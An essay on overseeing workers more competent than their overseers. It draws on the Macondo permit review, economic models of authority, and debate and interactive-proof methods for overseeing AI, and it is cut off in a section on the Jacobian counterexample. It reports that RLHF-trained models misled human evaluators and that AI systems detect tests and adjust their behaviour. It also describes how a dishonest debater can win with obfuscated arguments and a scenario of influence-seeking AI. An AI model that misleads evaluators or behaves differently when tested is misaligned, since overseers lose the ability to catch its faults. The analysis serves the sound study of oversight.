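# When the overseer is less competent than the worker: what human sign-off shows about overseeing AI

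## What it means to approve work one could not do

Human sign-off means holding work back until a named person approves it. Regulators use it for drilling plans, and armed forces use it for nuclear weapons (the two-person rule). Microsoft used it for foreign engineers, who worked on government systems through American "digital escorts". The person who approves the work often could not have done it, and this is increasingly true of people who approve the output of AI systems.

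A US regulator gave one such approval on 16 April 2010. BP had finished drilling an exploratory well called Macondo in the Gulf of Mexico and was preparing to seal it so that the rig, the Deepwater Horizon, could leave. Federal rules required a plug no more than 1,000 feet below the sea floor. BP asked the regulator, the Minerals Management Service, for permission to set a cement plug 3,000 feet down, and gave its reasons in 40 words. The agency approved the request in less than 90 minutes, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011). Four days later the well blew out, killing eleven men and spilling almost five million barrels of oil into the Gulf.

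Only one engineer reviewed drilling permits at the New Orleans district office, and he handled several hundred a year. Before granting this request he spoke to BP and learned that the plug had to sit deep to leave room for a lockdown sleeve, a fitting that holds the well's inner pipe to the wellhead. He told investigators that he thought installing the sleeve at that stage was a good idea, but admitted that he had no training or expertise in how to do it.

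His signature should not be blamed for the disaster. The cement at the bottom of the well failed, and the rig crew misread the test that should have revealed the failure. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) concluded that the review of BP's original drilling permit did not cause the blowout. But the Bureau was the old regulator under a new name and had a stake in the answer. The Commission's staff, however, listed the deep plug among the decisions that raised the risk when a safer option was available.

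The overseer is the person or system whose approval the work needs before it takes effect, here the permit engineer. The worker is the person or AI system that produced the work, here BP's engineers. The competence gap is how much better the worker is than the overseer at the skill the task needs. A fault is anything in the work that ought to stop approval, whether accidental or deliberate. Approval is ritual when the overseer would have given it whether or not the work had a fault.

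By that definition, the same office can give ritual approval for one kind of fault and real approval for another. The regulator's staff received charts of the pressures BP expected underground but did not review the numbers in them, and they knew of no case in which the agency had rejected an application over doubtful pressure predictions. For faults in those charts, approval was ritual in the strict sense. Yet on 10 March 2010 the same agency refused to let BP delay a scheduled test of the blowout preventer, the stack of valves meant to shut a well in an emergency.

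### Skill, information and authority

An overseer can lack the skill to understand the work, information about it, or the authority to refuse it. Distinguishing these problems is useful because fixing one does little to fix the others.

The agency's review of the lockdown sleeve shows a lack of skill. Nobody there asked whether BP could fit the sleeve without a deep plug, whether the plug should sit in heavy drilling mud rather than seawater, or whether it was wise to rely on a single barrier inside the well in the meantime. Someone who knew the trade might have asked all of these questions after reading BP's short list of steps, but a longer application would not have led reviewers without that knowledge to ask them.

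Reviewers lacked the information to check BP's compliance with the cement rule. The rule required cement around the innermost pipe to reach at least 500 feet above any layer holding oil or gas, and it was the only cementing requirement that staff routinely enforced. BP's applications gave the height of the top of the cement but not the height of the top oil or gas layer, so even an expert cementing engineer could not have calculated the distance between them. The Bureau noted that BP's full drilling programme ran to more than 100 pages, while the version attached to the permit application was a single page.

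Authority is harder to pin down, because what an overseer can refuse in practice depends partly on what he thinks will happen to him if he refuses or gives an opinion. Several times, agency staff noticed a risky feature in BP's design, or a safer one that BP had not used, and said nothing. They saw their job as checking compliance with specific rules. One said he might be held responsible if he gave advice and the design then caused problems. Yet there was a legal ground for refusing the deep plug, since the agency could allow a departure from its rules only if the alternative was at least as safe.

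Researchers on AI oversight have arrived at similar lists. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) names four necessary conditions, which are causal power (close to authority), epistemic access (both skill and information), self-control, and "fitting intentions" (which include a willingness to make the effort). The last condition is a useful addition. In mid-April 2010 BP filed three applications in two days, all with plain errors. One gave the width of the same pipe as 7 inches on one page and 9 inches on another. All three stated less than half the volume of cement that BP planned to pump. The agency approved them all. Noticing the mismatched widths took no special skill, only time and attention, and an engineer with several hundred permits a year may have had little of either.

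### What a signature is for

So far this report has treated a signature as a way to catch faults. A signature can also confirm that someone entitled to decide has authorised the work, and establish who answers for it afterwards, and it may have other purposes too. American food and drug regulations distinguish between such purposes. Under *Signature manifestations* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules, a signed electronic record must show what the signature means, for example review, approval, responsibility or authorship.

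A signature can fail completely as a check on the work and still serve other purposes, such as assigning liability. On 15 April 2010, the day before the plug request, BP wanted to put off maintenance on two seals in the blowout preventer. Transocean, which owned the rig, wanted an email in which BP accepted liability if both seals failed. BP's wells team leader sent one within minutes of hearing about it, after little or no analysis of the seals' condition, as far as the Bureau's investigators could tell. The investigators did not find that the seals contributed to the disaster. The email settled who would pay, but it was worthless as a check on the equipment.

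People can also keep the right to authorise work when they are far less competent than the worker. A homeowner cannot check an architect's beam calculations, but the builder should not start without her consent, because it is her house and her money. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that even an agent that predicts a decision's consequences more accurately than every engineer on the project may have no right to make it, because the decision trades off costs, risks and obligations that the project's owners answer for. This argument is about rights, so it would hold even if the owners never caught an error, and it gives no reason to think they would catch any.

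Responsibility is harder to separate from competence. According to *Don't blame me* (2026), a person is morally responsible for a bad outcome only if their actions helped cause it and they understood the situation well enough. Participants in that research who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. An institution can record an overseer's name on a form regardless of what the overseer understood, but this doesn't settle whether the overseer deserves the blame. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that making people responsible for harm without giving them the means to prevent it creates an illusion of control.

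### Why a high approval rate proves little

A low failure rate is weaker evidence that a check is mere ritual than people often assume. Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 items, of which 10 are faulty, and she catches half the faults and wrongly refuses 2% of the good items. She stops 5 faulty items and about 20 good ones. Approving the remaining 97.5% may look like rubber-stamping, but she has halved the number of faults that get through.

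In general, if *p* is the share of items that are faulty, *c* the catch rate (the share of faulty items that the overseer stops) and *f* the share of good items that she wrongly refuses, then

$$\text{approval rate} = (1-p)(1-f) + p(1-c)$$

With *p* at 0.01, moving the catch rate from zero to perfect changes the approval rate by one percentage point. Small differences in how often overseers refuse good work easily swamp that, as four imaginary overseers show:

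| Overseer | Faults stopped (of 10) | Good items refused (of 990) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Never makes a mistake | 10 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Catches half, wrongly refuses 2% | 5 | about 20 | 97.5% |
| Refuses 2.5% at random | 0.25 on average | about 25 | 97.5% |

The perfect overseer approves more work than the mediocre one. The mediocre one approves at the same rate as someone who refuses items at random, whose sign-off is pure ritual because the refusals have nothing to do with faults.

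Only the catch rate tells them apart, and it has to be read alongside wrongful refusals, because an overseer who refuses everything catches every fault. An ordinary approval log records the faults the overseer caught but not the ones the overseer missed. The regulator filed BP's three faulty applications as ordinary approvals. They drew attention because eleven people died and a presidential commission then reviewed the paperwork. To measure a catch rate without waiting for an accident, someone has to know in advance which items are bad. The usual way is to plant faults among the real work and count how many the overseer catches.

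### The dilettante and the expert

The general problem is older than computers. The sociologist Max Weber described it in work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates largely to the years before the First World War. He wrote in *Bureaucracy* that the political "master" always finds himself before the trained official "in the position of a dilettante facing the expert", whether the master is a monarch, a parliament, an elected president or the people voting in a referendum.

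The shortfalls at the Minerals Management Service all have counterparts in Weber's account. The dilettante obviously lacks skill, and officials widen their lead by keeping what they know secret, since a poorly informed parliament is weak. Even full legal authority may have little effect. When Frederick the Great issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Weber's account also fairly describes BP and its regulator, because he thought that private business, in its own field, was the one group that knew more than officials, since a firm loses money when it miscalculates and a civil servant does not.

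Weber argued that being indispensable does not in itself give experts power. If it did, slaves would have held power wherever an economy depended on them. Rulers also tried to protect themselves by gathering specialists into councils and keeping "one expert in check by others", though Weber did not think anyone could say in general how well this worked.

### Training on approval

Much of this carries over to AI. A short essay by yondonfu, *Supervising unreliable experts*, argues that firms have always had to supervise people who know more than their managers, and do so through peer review, reporting lines and retrospectives, which also teach managers enough to ask better questions. But unlike Weber's official, an AI model is partly a product of human approval.

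In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training chatbots, people rate or compare a model's answers. A second model learns to predict those judgements. The developers then adjust the first model, over many rounds, so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If raters overlook a fault in an answer, they rate it as highly as a sound one. If the faulty answer also reads better, they rate it higher, and the training pushes the model towards such answers even if no one, including the model, intends this.

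In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), RLHF raised human approval by 6 to 9 percentage points on question answering, depending on the reward used, and by 14 on programming, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators' error rate on question answering rose from 40.8% to 48.2% in one set-up and from 42.9% to 58.5% in another, where they did worse than a coin toss. These were 2024 models, and models trained on a more accurate reward misled people far less often when they were wrong. So the damage seems to come from the gap between what people approve and what is correct, and that gap should tend to grow as the work gets harder for people to judge.

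Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares two definitions of it. In 2016, the problem was how to make good use of limited human oversight. By 2022, Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* defined it as how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The New Orleans permit office had both problems, because one engineer had too many applications to review and did not understand the lockdown sleeve.

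In 2022 the second problem was still partly hypothetical, and Anthropic's researchers noted that no existing system broadly exceeded human abilities. The company has since announced that its model Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Most work can't be checked by a program the way that proof can, and *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

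Paul Christiano, introduced in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) as the inventor of RLHF, expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, reported by Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he said that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for. This problem did not arise with BP's engineers, because none of their applications were tests. If an AI worker can tell when it is being tested, the catch rate in tests may reveal little about the faults it produces the rest of the time.

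## Why an uninformed superior approves: the economics of authority

The rulers Weber described had full legal power over their officials but often could not use it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) turned his observation into an economic model. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. In New Orleans, the permit engineer had formal authority over the depth of BP's plug, but BP had most of the real authority.

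The overseer can overrule the worker whenever she likes, but if she knows much less than he does, she will probably replace his choice with a worse one. She therefore signs, even if she is neither lazy nor foolish.

### The model

An overseer (the "principal" in economics) and a worker (the "agent") can carry out one project from a list of at least three, or none. At the start all the projects look alike to both of them, and some are so bad that picking at random would be worse than doing nothing.

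The worker and the overseer each choose how hard to try to find out what the projects are worth. The worker succeeds with probability *e* and the overseer with probability *E*. Each learns the value of every project if they succeed and nothing if they fail.

If the overseer succeeds, she picks her favourite project, which is worth *B* to her. If only the worker succeeds, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth α*B* to her on average. The number α is congruence, or how far the worker's preferred choice also serves the overseer. In the simplest version only two projects are worth considering, her favourite and his, and α is the probability that they are the same one. If neither succeeds, they do nothing and get nothing. The overseer's expected payoff is therefore

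$$EB + (1-E)e\alpha B - g(E)$$

The term *EB* covers cases where she knows enough to choose for herself. The middle term covers cases where she is uninformed (probability 1 − *E*) but the worker is informed (probability *e*), so she approves his proposal and gets α*B*. The last term, *g*(*E*), is the time and effort she spends checking.

When she checks a little more, she gets *B* slightly more often, but in those cases she gives up the *e*α*B* that she would have got anyway by signing. The gain per unit of extra checking is

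$$B - e\alpha B = B(1-e\alpha)$$

and she should keep checking until the next unit costs more than that.

Let *B* be 100. With a mediocre worker, who finds the answer 80% of the time (*e* = 0.8) and whose congruence (α) is 0.6, the gain is 100 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.6) = 52. With an excellent worker, at *e* = 0.99 and α = 0.98, it is about 3. How much she then checks depends on the cost, which the table assumes is 50*E*². I chose that function only to make the arithmetic easy.

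| | Mediocre worker | Excellent worker |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per unit of extra checking | 52 | about 3 |
| Best chance of being informed (*E*) | 52% | 3% |
| Payoff if she never checks | 48 | 97.0 |
| Payoff with the best amount of checking | 61.5 | 97.1 |

Checking the mediocre worker gains the superior 13.5 points. Checking the excellent one gains her less than a twentieth of a point, so if opening the file lost her a tenth of a point, she would be right never to open it. She would then approve everything unread, yet be much better off than with the mediocre worker, whose work she checked half the time. Users might approve nearly everything an AI coding tool proposes for the same innocent reason.

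In this version the overseer and the worker investigate at the same time, so part of the value of checking is insurance against the worker finding nothing. An overseer who signs off finished work already has a proposal. In that case, which Aghion and Tirole also cover, *e* drops out and the gain from checking becomes *B*(1 − α), which is 40 for the mediocre worker and 2 for the excellent one. Whether she reads a finished file then depends on how far she trusts the worker's choices, and no longer on his diligence.

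The overseer's catch rate can therefore fall sharply when the worker is better, even though she approves far fewer faulty proposals. Suppose a proposal is faulty if it isn't her favourite project, and checking is equally hard with either worker. Of every 100 proposals from the mediocre worker, 40 are faulty and she catches 40% of those, so 24 get through. Of every 100 from the excellent worker, 2 are faulty and she catches 2% of those, so about 2 get through.

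### Overload, urgency and shared responsibility

An overseer can also lose control because she has too many people to oversee. If how hard it is to check each worker depends on her total attention, and she has ten workers like the mediocre one, her chance of being informed about any one of them falls from 52% to about 5%. Aghion and Tirole think this has an advantage, because a worker tries harder when his overseer is too busy to overrule him and waste his effort. They conclude that the best organisations always overload their managers to some extent. A manager who only promised to spend her time elsewhere would not be believable, because she could break the promise. Overloading managers may be sensible for a company that wants initiative from its divisions, but it is a poor reason for a drilling regulator to have only one permit engineer.

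Whether checking discourages effort also depends on how the two people's efforts combine. *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) shows that checking can motivate the worker when the two want similar things and the overseer's information helps both. Its example is Steve Jobs at Apple, who once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box and whose designers often said that his interventions motivated them. Whether checking motivates or discourages hardly matters for AI workers, since they have little effort to withhold, but the gain from checking a trusted worker is still small.

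Urgency makes careful checking expensive. In Aghion and Tirole's version, a product becomes obsolete after a time *T* and earns nothing while the overseer investigates. If she starts with a chance *h* per day of learning the truth, and we ignore interest, she should sign at once whenever

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \geq hT$$

Suppose *h* is 10% a day. She signs without reading if the product's remaining life is 15 days or less when α is 0.6, and even if it is 490 days when α is 0.98.

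Adding superiors may not help. Suppose two partners split the profits from the mediocre worker's projects and either can check them. Each gets only half the benefit of checking, and each hopes the other will do it. Under the same assumptions as above, each partner is informed 21% of the time and at least one is informed 37% of the time, compared with 52% for a sole owner. But extra partners improve the check if everyone can do a little checking with almost no effort and nobody can do much more. Superiors with different aims may veto more, or the worker may play them off against each other.

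The worker may also prefer to keep the overseer ignorant. He may have background information that would make her investigation easier. If she becomes informed and chooses the project, he gets on average a share β of his best possible benefit. If she stays uninformed, he gets his favourite project with probability *e*. So he gains from telling her only if β is greater than *e*. A worker who nearly always finds the answer therefore has little reason to share what he knows, unless he expects her choice to suit him almost as well as his own. This fits well with Weber's description of officials as secretive.

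### When someone has to pay the overseer

The overseer in this model keeps the profits, so she has her own reason to care about faults. Many people who check AI output are employees with a much smaller stake. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to an employee who works alongside an AI. They describe the danger that people "fall asleep at the wheel". If the employee has the final say, her gain from making an effort has the same form as the overseer's gain from checking, and it shrinks as the AI improves.

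In one worked example, the AI has the final say and finds the right project half the time. The employer then gets only 75% of the best possible payoff, even if employer and employee want exactly the same thing. The employee would always find the right project without the AI, giving the employer the full payoff, but she finds it only half the time when the AI is there. An employer may therefore do better with a less reliable AI, or with none.

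Paying people for accuracy can encourage vigilance, but it gets expensive as the AI makes fewer errors. Suppose the AI is wrong on a share *p* of items and a checker earns a reward *R* for every item that ends up correct. Vigilance raises her pay only on items the AI got wrong, so the reward for vigilance is proportional to *pR*. If the AI's errors fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, *R* must rise a hundredfold to keep her equally vigilant. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon and prove that no payment rule based only on observed accuracy avoids this problem. For more elaborate rules, the minimum payment they prove grows more slowly, but it still has no upper limit as errors approach zero.

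Their solution is for the employer to plant faults by making the AI give a wrong answer on a known share of items, and to pay the checker a bonus for each one she corrects. Her reward for vigilance then depends on how common the planted faults are and how large the bonus is, even if the AI's own errors become rare. But if she can tell the planted faults from ordinary work, she can save her effort for them. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* also concludes from Bastani and Cachon's research that an AI with predictable weak spots is cheaper to oversee than a uniformly reliable one, because people know where to look.

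These models still leave out the competence gap. Aghion and Tirole mention the relative competence of the two parties only in a footnote, as something their approach doesn't rule out. A less competent overseer could be modelled as someone who needs more effort to check, but she would still understand everything once she had made that effort. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes skill directly. In its model, the benefit of checking depends on how often the AI is wrong, how likely the person is to notice, and how well she could redo the task herself. Under the paper's illustrative formula, cutting the AI's error rate to a tenth multiplies the minimum skill at which checking is worthwhile by ten. Tiny differences in skill can also produce sharply different behaviour. Even without bias or misjudgement, less skilled people hand work over and stop checking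 it because the benefit to them doesn't justify the effort.

The evidence that better AI makes people check less carefully is suggestive but not strong. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés, some with help from an AI. Collins (2024) reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with an AI that was 75% accurate, and 74.4% with one that was 85% accurate. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. He also notes that the better AI would have scored 85% by itself, so the recruiters would have done better to approve its recommendations unread than to overrule some of them.

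### Workers who might do harm

All the arguments for signing unread depend on α being positive, which means that the worker's proposal, even if second-best, on average leaves the overseer better off than doing nothing. If α were negative, an uninformed overseer should refuse everything. Aghion and Tirole mention the possibility of a "very negative" α in a footnote, as a reason for the overseer to keep formal authority. They don't model how she should use that authority against a worker who intends harm, such as a saboteur among the engineers whom Microsoft's digital escorts supervised.

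A worker can be dangerous even if it is rarely harmful. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 proposals each gain the overseer 98 points, and the other one loses her 100,000. The average is about −2 points per proposal, so she loses on average by signing everything. But until the bad proposal arrives, she will see exactly what she would expect to see from the excellent worker.

The model also assumes that the overseer knows α. In practice she has to estimate it, largely by checking, and once she stops checking she may not notice that it has fallen. Her approval rate is a poor substitute for checking. In the RLHF experiments described earlier, human approval rose while correctness barely changed, so an evaluator who judged the AI by how often she approved its answers would have come to trust it more without good reason.

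An ignorant overseer can still protect herself if one of the projects would hurt her and the worker can prove which one it is. She can refuse to sign until he shows that his proposal is a different one, even if she has no idea which project is best. This works only with what Aghion and Tirole call "hard" information, which the other party can verify without further work once they have seen it. The Minerals Management Service could have demanded proof that a deep plug was at least as safe as a shallow one, but an engineer with no training in lockdown sleeves might not have been able to tell good proof from bad.

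### Are smarter agents more troublesome?

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson disputes the idea that if overseers check capable workers less, they will suffer more as workers become more capable. Christiano had described a gradual catastrophe in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, such as profit, and some come to seek influence for its own sake, until people lose control of where society is going.

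Hanson read this as a claim about agency failure, meaning that people get less of what they want from those who act for them. Agents can also earn "agency rents", which are extra gains they get because nobody can see everything they know and do. Hanson finds it plausible that such losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. He writes that the literature "has not found that smarter agents are more problematic, all else equal". Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely smart, and the losses in these models are typically modest. He asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He suspects that the child is better off with smarter agents, and he puts the burden of argument on those who think that AI is radically different.

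Aghion and Tirole's model partly supports him. In the worked example, the overseer's payoff rises from 61.5 to 97.1 when she gets the better worker, even though she almost stops checking. A more capable worker benefits her as long as α is positive, but does her more harm if α is negative and she keeps signing without reading. The model takes α as given, so it doesn't show whether congruence would hold up as AI systems become more capable, and "all else equal" sets the same question aside.

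Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied to Hanson in 2020 with *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* They asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous agency rents, and he said it didn't. In his scenario, AI systems could collect ordinary rents and grow influential, and the serious losses would come later, for example through conflict with people. Models of agency rents don't cover what agents do with their gains.

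Carlier and Davidson also questioned how much the literature could show about a large gap in intelligence. After what they called extensive searching, including asking several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that economists could certainly build such models but had mostly been asking other questions. They added that the literature's results are brittle, because small changes in a model's assumptions can change its conclusions. They quoted a standard textbook, *Contract Theory*, which says that researchers can obtain very few general results about the form of the best contracts.

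Their other objection is that most models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent. They asked the economist Daniel Garrett about a hypothetical AI system that controls the climate and has the task of reducing carbon dioxide. Garrett replied that the principal might think capturing the gas is the only way to do this, and not know of a chemical reaction that would also reduce it but indirectly kill everyone. She could then reward the agent for killing everyone. Garrett suggested that economists may have neglected this kind of case because the conclusion follows so immediately, and he warned against reading the literature as proof that such cases can't happen.

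In the comments on Carlier and Davidson's post, Hanson denied having called the literature strong evidence against large rents and said he had only made a claim about the burden of argument. He also said that people make their complaint, that the models rest on doubtful assumptions and the conclusions are sensitive to them, about every kind of economic theory. When Carlier and Davidson tried to narrow their objections, he replied that "brittle" and "limited" were exactly the generic complaints he meant.

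I think Hanson is right that brittleness would count equally against economic models that he and his critics both find useful. The point about intelligence gaps is more specific. It concerns which models economists have built, so rebutting it means producing models in which a weak principal oversees a much more capable agent. Huang and colleagues' model comes close, since its checker can be much less reliable than the AI, and the institution can end up worse off for having adopted it. But that AI only makes mistakes at random. It has no aims of its own and doesn't choose errors the checker will miss.

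## When checking is easier than doing: the theory of proofs and debate

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied a case that most economic models leave out, in which the worker is far more capable than the overseer and will say anything to get a claim approved. They found that the overseer can sometimes reliably judge a claim that she could never have worked out herself.

### The colour-blind checker

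Suppose the overseer is red-green colour-blind and the worker isn't. He hands her two balls that look identical to her and claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin in secret to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks him whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, he can always tell. If they are the same, he can only guess, and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, and the chance of doing so twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

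She ends up with good evidence of a difference she still can't see. How much it should convince her depends on what she believed beforehand. If she had thought there was only a 1% chance that the balls differed, ten right answers should raise it to about 91%.

The test works because she picks the question and he can neither see nor predict her choice. If a mirror behind her let him see whether she swapped the balls, he would give ten right answers even if both balls were red. If she swapped the balls every other time instead of tossing a coin, he would soon learn the pattern. The rounds also have to be independent, with a fresh toss each time. If she tossed once and then asked about the same swap ten times, one lucky guess would let him get all ten right.

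Ordinary paperwork rarely meets these conditions. The drilling regulator's staff routinely enforced only one cementing rule, so BP's engineers could easily have predicted what the staff would check. The reviewers also had no question about the lockdown sleeve that BP could have answered well only if the deep plug was safe.

### Certificates and interactive proofs

An overseer doesn't need to question the worker about some claims, because the worker can supply evidence that settles them. It takes a while to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Computer scientists call such evidence a certificate. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has a short certificate that is quick to check, however long it takes to find.

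Certificates are less useful to someone who approves work, because she usually wants to know that it has no faults. A single clash proves that a conference timetable is faulty, but to prove that there are no clashes, the worker may have no shorter proof than the whole timetable checked against everyone's diary.

Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s, can deal with many claims of this second kind. A prover with unlimited ability answers questions from a verifier who has little time but can toss coins. The method must be complete, meaning an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. It must also be sound, meaning no prover has more than a small chance of convincing her of a false one. The ball test is complete, and after ten rounds the chance of a false claim passing is at most 1 in 1,024.

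In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other researchers' work, proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. But the verifier in this theory is a program that makes no mistakes, and someone must state the claim mathematically before the questioning starts. To do that for "this drilling plan is safe", someone would first have to decide what counts as safe.

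### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 to apply this idea to questions in ordinary language. Two AI systems give different answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which one won. Developers would train both systems to win. The proposal assumes that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one, which would make honesty the best strategy.

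The full case for a complicated answer branches into supporting claims, each with its own support, and may be too long for anyone to read. The judge follows only one path through it. The opponent attacks the supporting claim it thinks is weakest, the first debater defends that claim, and they continue until they reach a disagreement simple enough for the judge to check. In New Orleans, an opponent of BP might have asked whether the company could fit the lockdown sleeve without a deep plug. That question is narrower than whether the plan was wise, and the permit engineer wouldn't have needed the expertise to think of it himself.

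Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that, with perfect play, a judge who has time to check only a short certificate can reach the right answer to any problem in the class that Shamir's theorem covers. Perfect play is a strong assumption, because it requires the honest debater to find the flaw in every false argument. The theory also needs the judge to rule correctly on the last simple claim, and experiments have to test whether real judges do.

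### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, a way for a dishonest debater to win even against a capable opponent.

Two debaters are given a huge number that isn't prime. The honest debater knows from a quick test that the number must have factors, but neither debater can find them. The dishonest one says that the number is prime. To support this, it divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that there is no factor in it. The honest debater knows that one of those claims is false but doesn't know which, and if it challenges one at random, it will pick the wrong one 99 times out of 100. Here the honest debater could show the judge the quick test instead, but many questions have no such shortcut. The judge can't reject all long arguments either, because many true conclusions need them.

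Neither the dishonest debater nor its opponent knows where the flaw is. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras used this in 2025 in prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks its argument into steps, and the estimator only has to say how likely each step is to be true. To win, the prover has to show that the estimates are wrong, and the debate continues on the disputed steps. In the example, the estimator could give each of the 100 claims a 99% chance of being true. If the claims were independent, the chance that all of them were true, as the argument requires, would be only 37%, so the conclusion is no longer established. The prover could improve on these estimates only if it knew which range contained the factor.

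Under this method, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. However, an estimator could cast the same slight doubt on each step of a sound 100-step argument, and the prover would struggle to show that 99% should have been 100%. The guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions survive small changes in the estimates. A true claim that depends on a long chain of essential steps may not have a stable argument.

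### When the person checking makes mistakes

Human overseers also slip when they carry out a check, and Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, add these slips to the theory. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check when the overseer carries it out correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that she does carry it out correctly. In the worst case every slip lets a false claim through, so its chance of passing one check is at most

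$$1 - c(1-q)$$

For a true claim, the worst case is that every slip makes her reject it. Its chance of surviving *n* checks can then be as low as *c*ⁿ, even if the worker answers every question properly. In the ball test *q* is one half, and ten rounds give these limits:

| Checks carried out correctly | Chance that a false claim passes | Chance that a true claim passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,024 | 100% |
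| 99% | at most 1 in 927 | at least 90% |
| 90% | at most 1 in 395 | at least 35% |

A careless checker is still hard to fool, but she may reject an honest worker almost two-thirds of the time, and extra rounds raise that rate.

The number of checks can also grow too large. In the paper's running example, an AI system proposes a conference timetable, and the organiser checks requirements chosen at random each time, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. If the timetable breaks one of 100 requirements, each check has a 1 in 100 chance of landing on that requirement. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly and will accept at most a 5% chance of approving a faulty timetable, she needs more than 300 checks. She would do better to check the whole list twice, which takes 200 checks and would catch the fault 99% of the time if her mistakes in the two rounds were independent.

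Random questions work well when each one tests the whole claim, as every swap of the balls does. Rūsiņš Freivalds found such a test for multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. To check that *A* times *B* equals *C*, the checker picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If *C* is wrong, the two results will differ at least half the time. For tables with 100 rows and columns, each test takes about 3% of the work of the full multiplication.

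Zhang and colleagues compare five of these tests with one full multiplication, both done by a person with the same total effort. The chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most 3.3% with the five tests. It is at most 6.2% with the full multiplication, because the person is more likely to make a mistake in a long calculation. But these figures depend on assumed levels of mental load. If the long calculation were half as demanding as they assume, its limit would fall to 3.4%, and the person would also accept correct answers more reliably than with the five tests.

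No people took part, so the value of *c* for real overseers is unknown. Measuring it would be difficult, because the limit has to hold even against a worker who gives accurate answers but arranges them to confuse the overseer. A good average score with cooperative workers wouldn't show that it does.

Conversation without fixed checks offers no such guarantee. The same researchers studied a weaker AI model questioning a stronger one about very hard exam questions. The weaker model accepted 32% of the stronger model's wrong first answers and 25% of its right ones.

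### Two cases where a weak checker was enough

In July 2026 an AI system helped settle the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 algebra problem, with an answer that is easy to check. The conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a rule stretches space around each point. If it is never zero, different inputs that are close enough together always give different outputs. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is also the same everywhere, no two inputs give the same output, however far apart they are.

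Terence Tao, a mathematician, explains the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. It is the rule

$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who can do arithmetic with fractions can confirm this. With the second input, for example, the last line comes to 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

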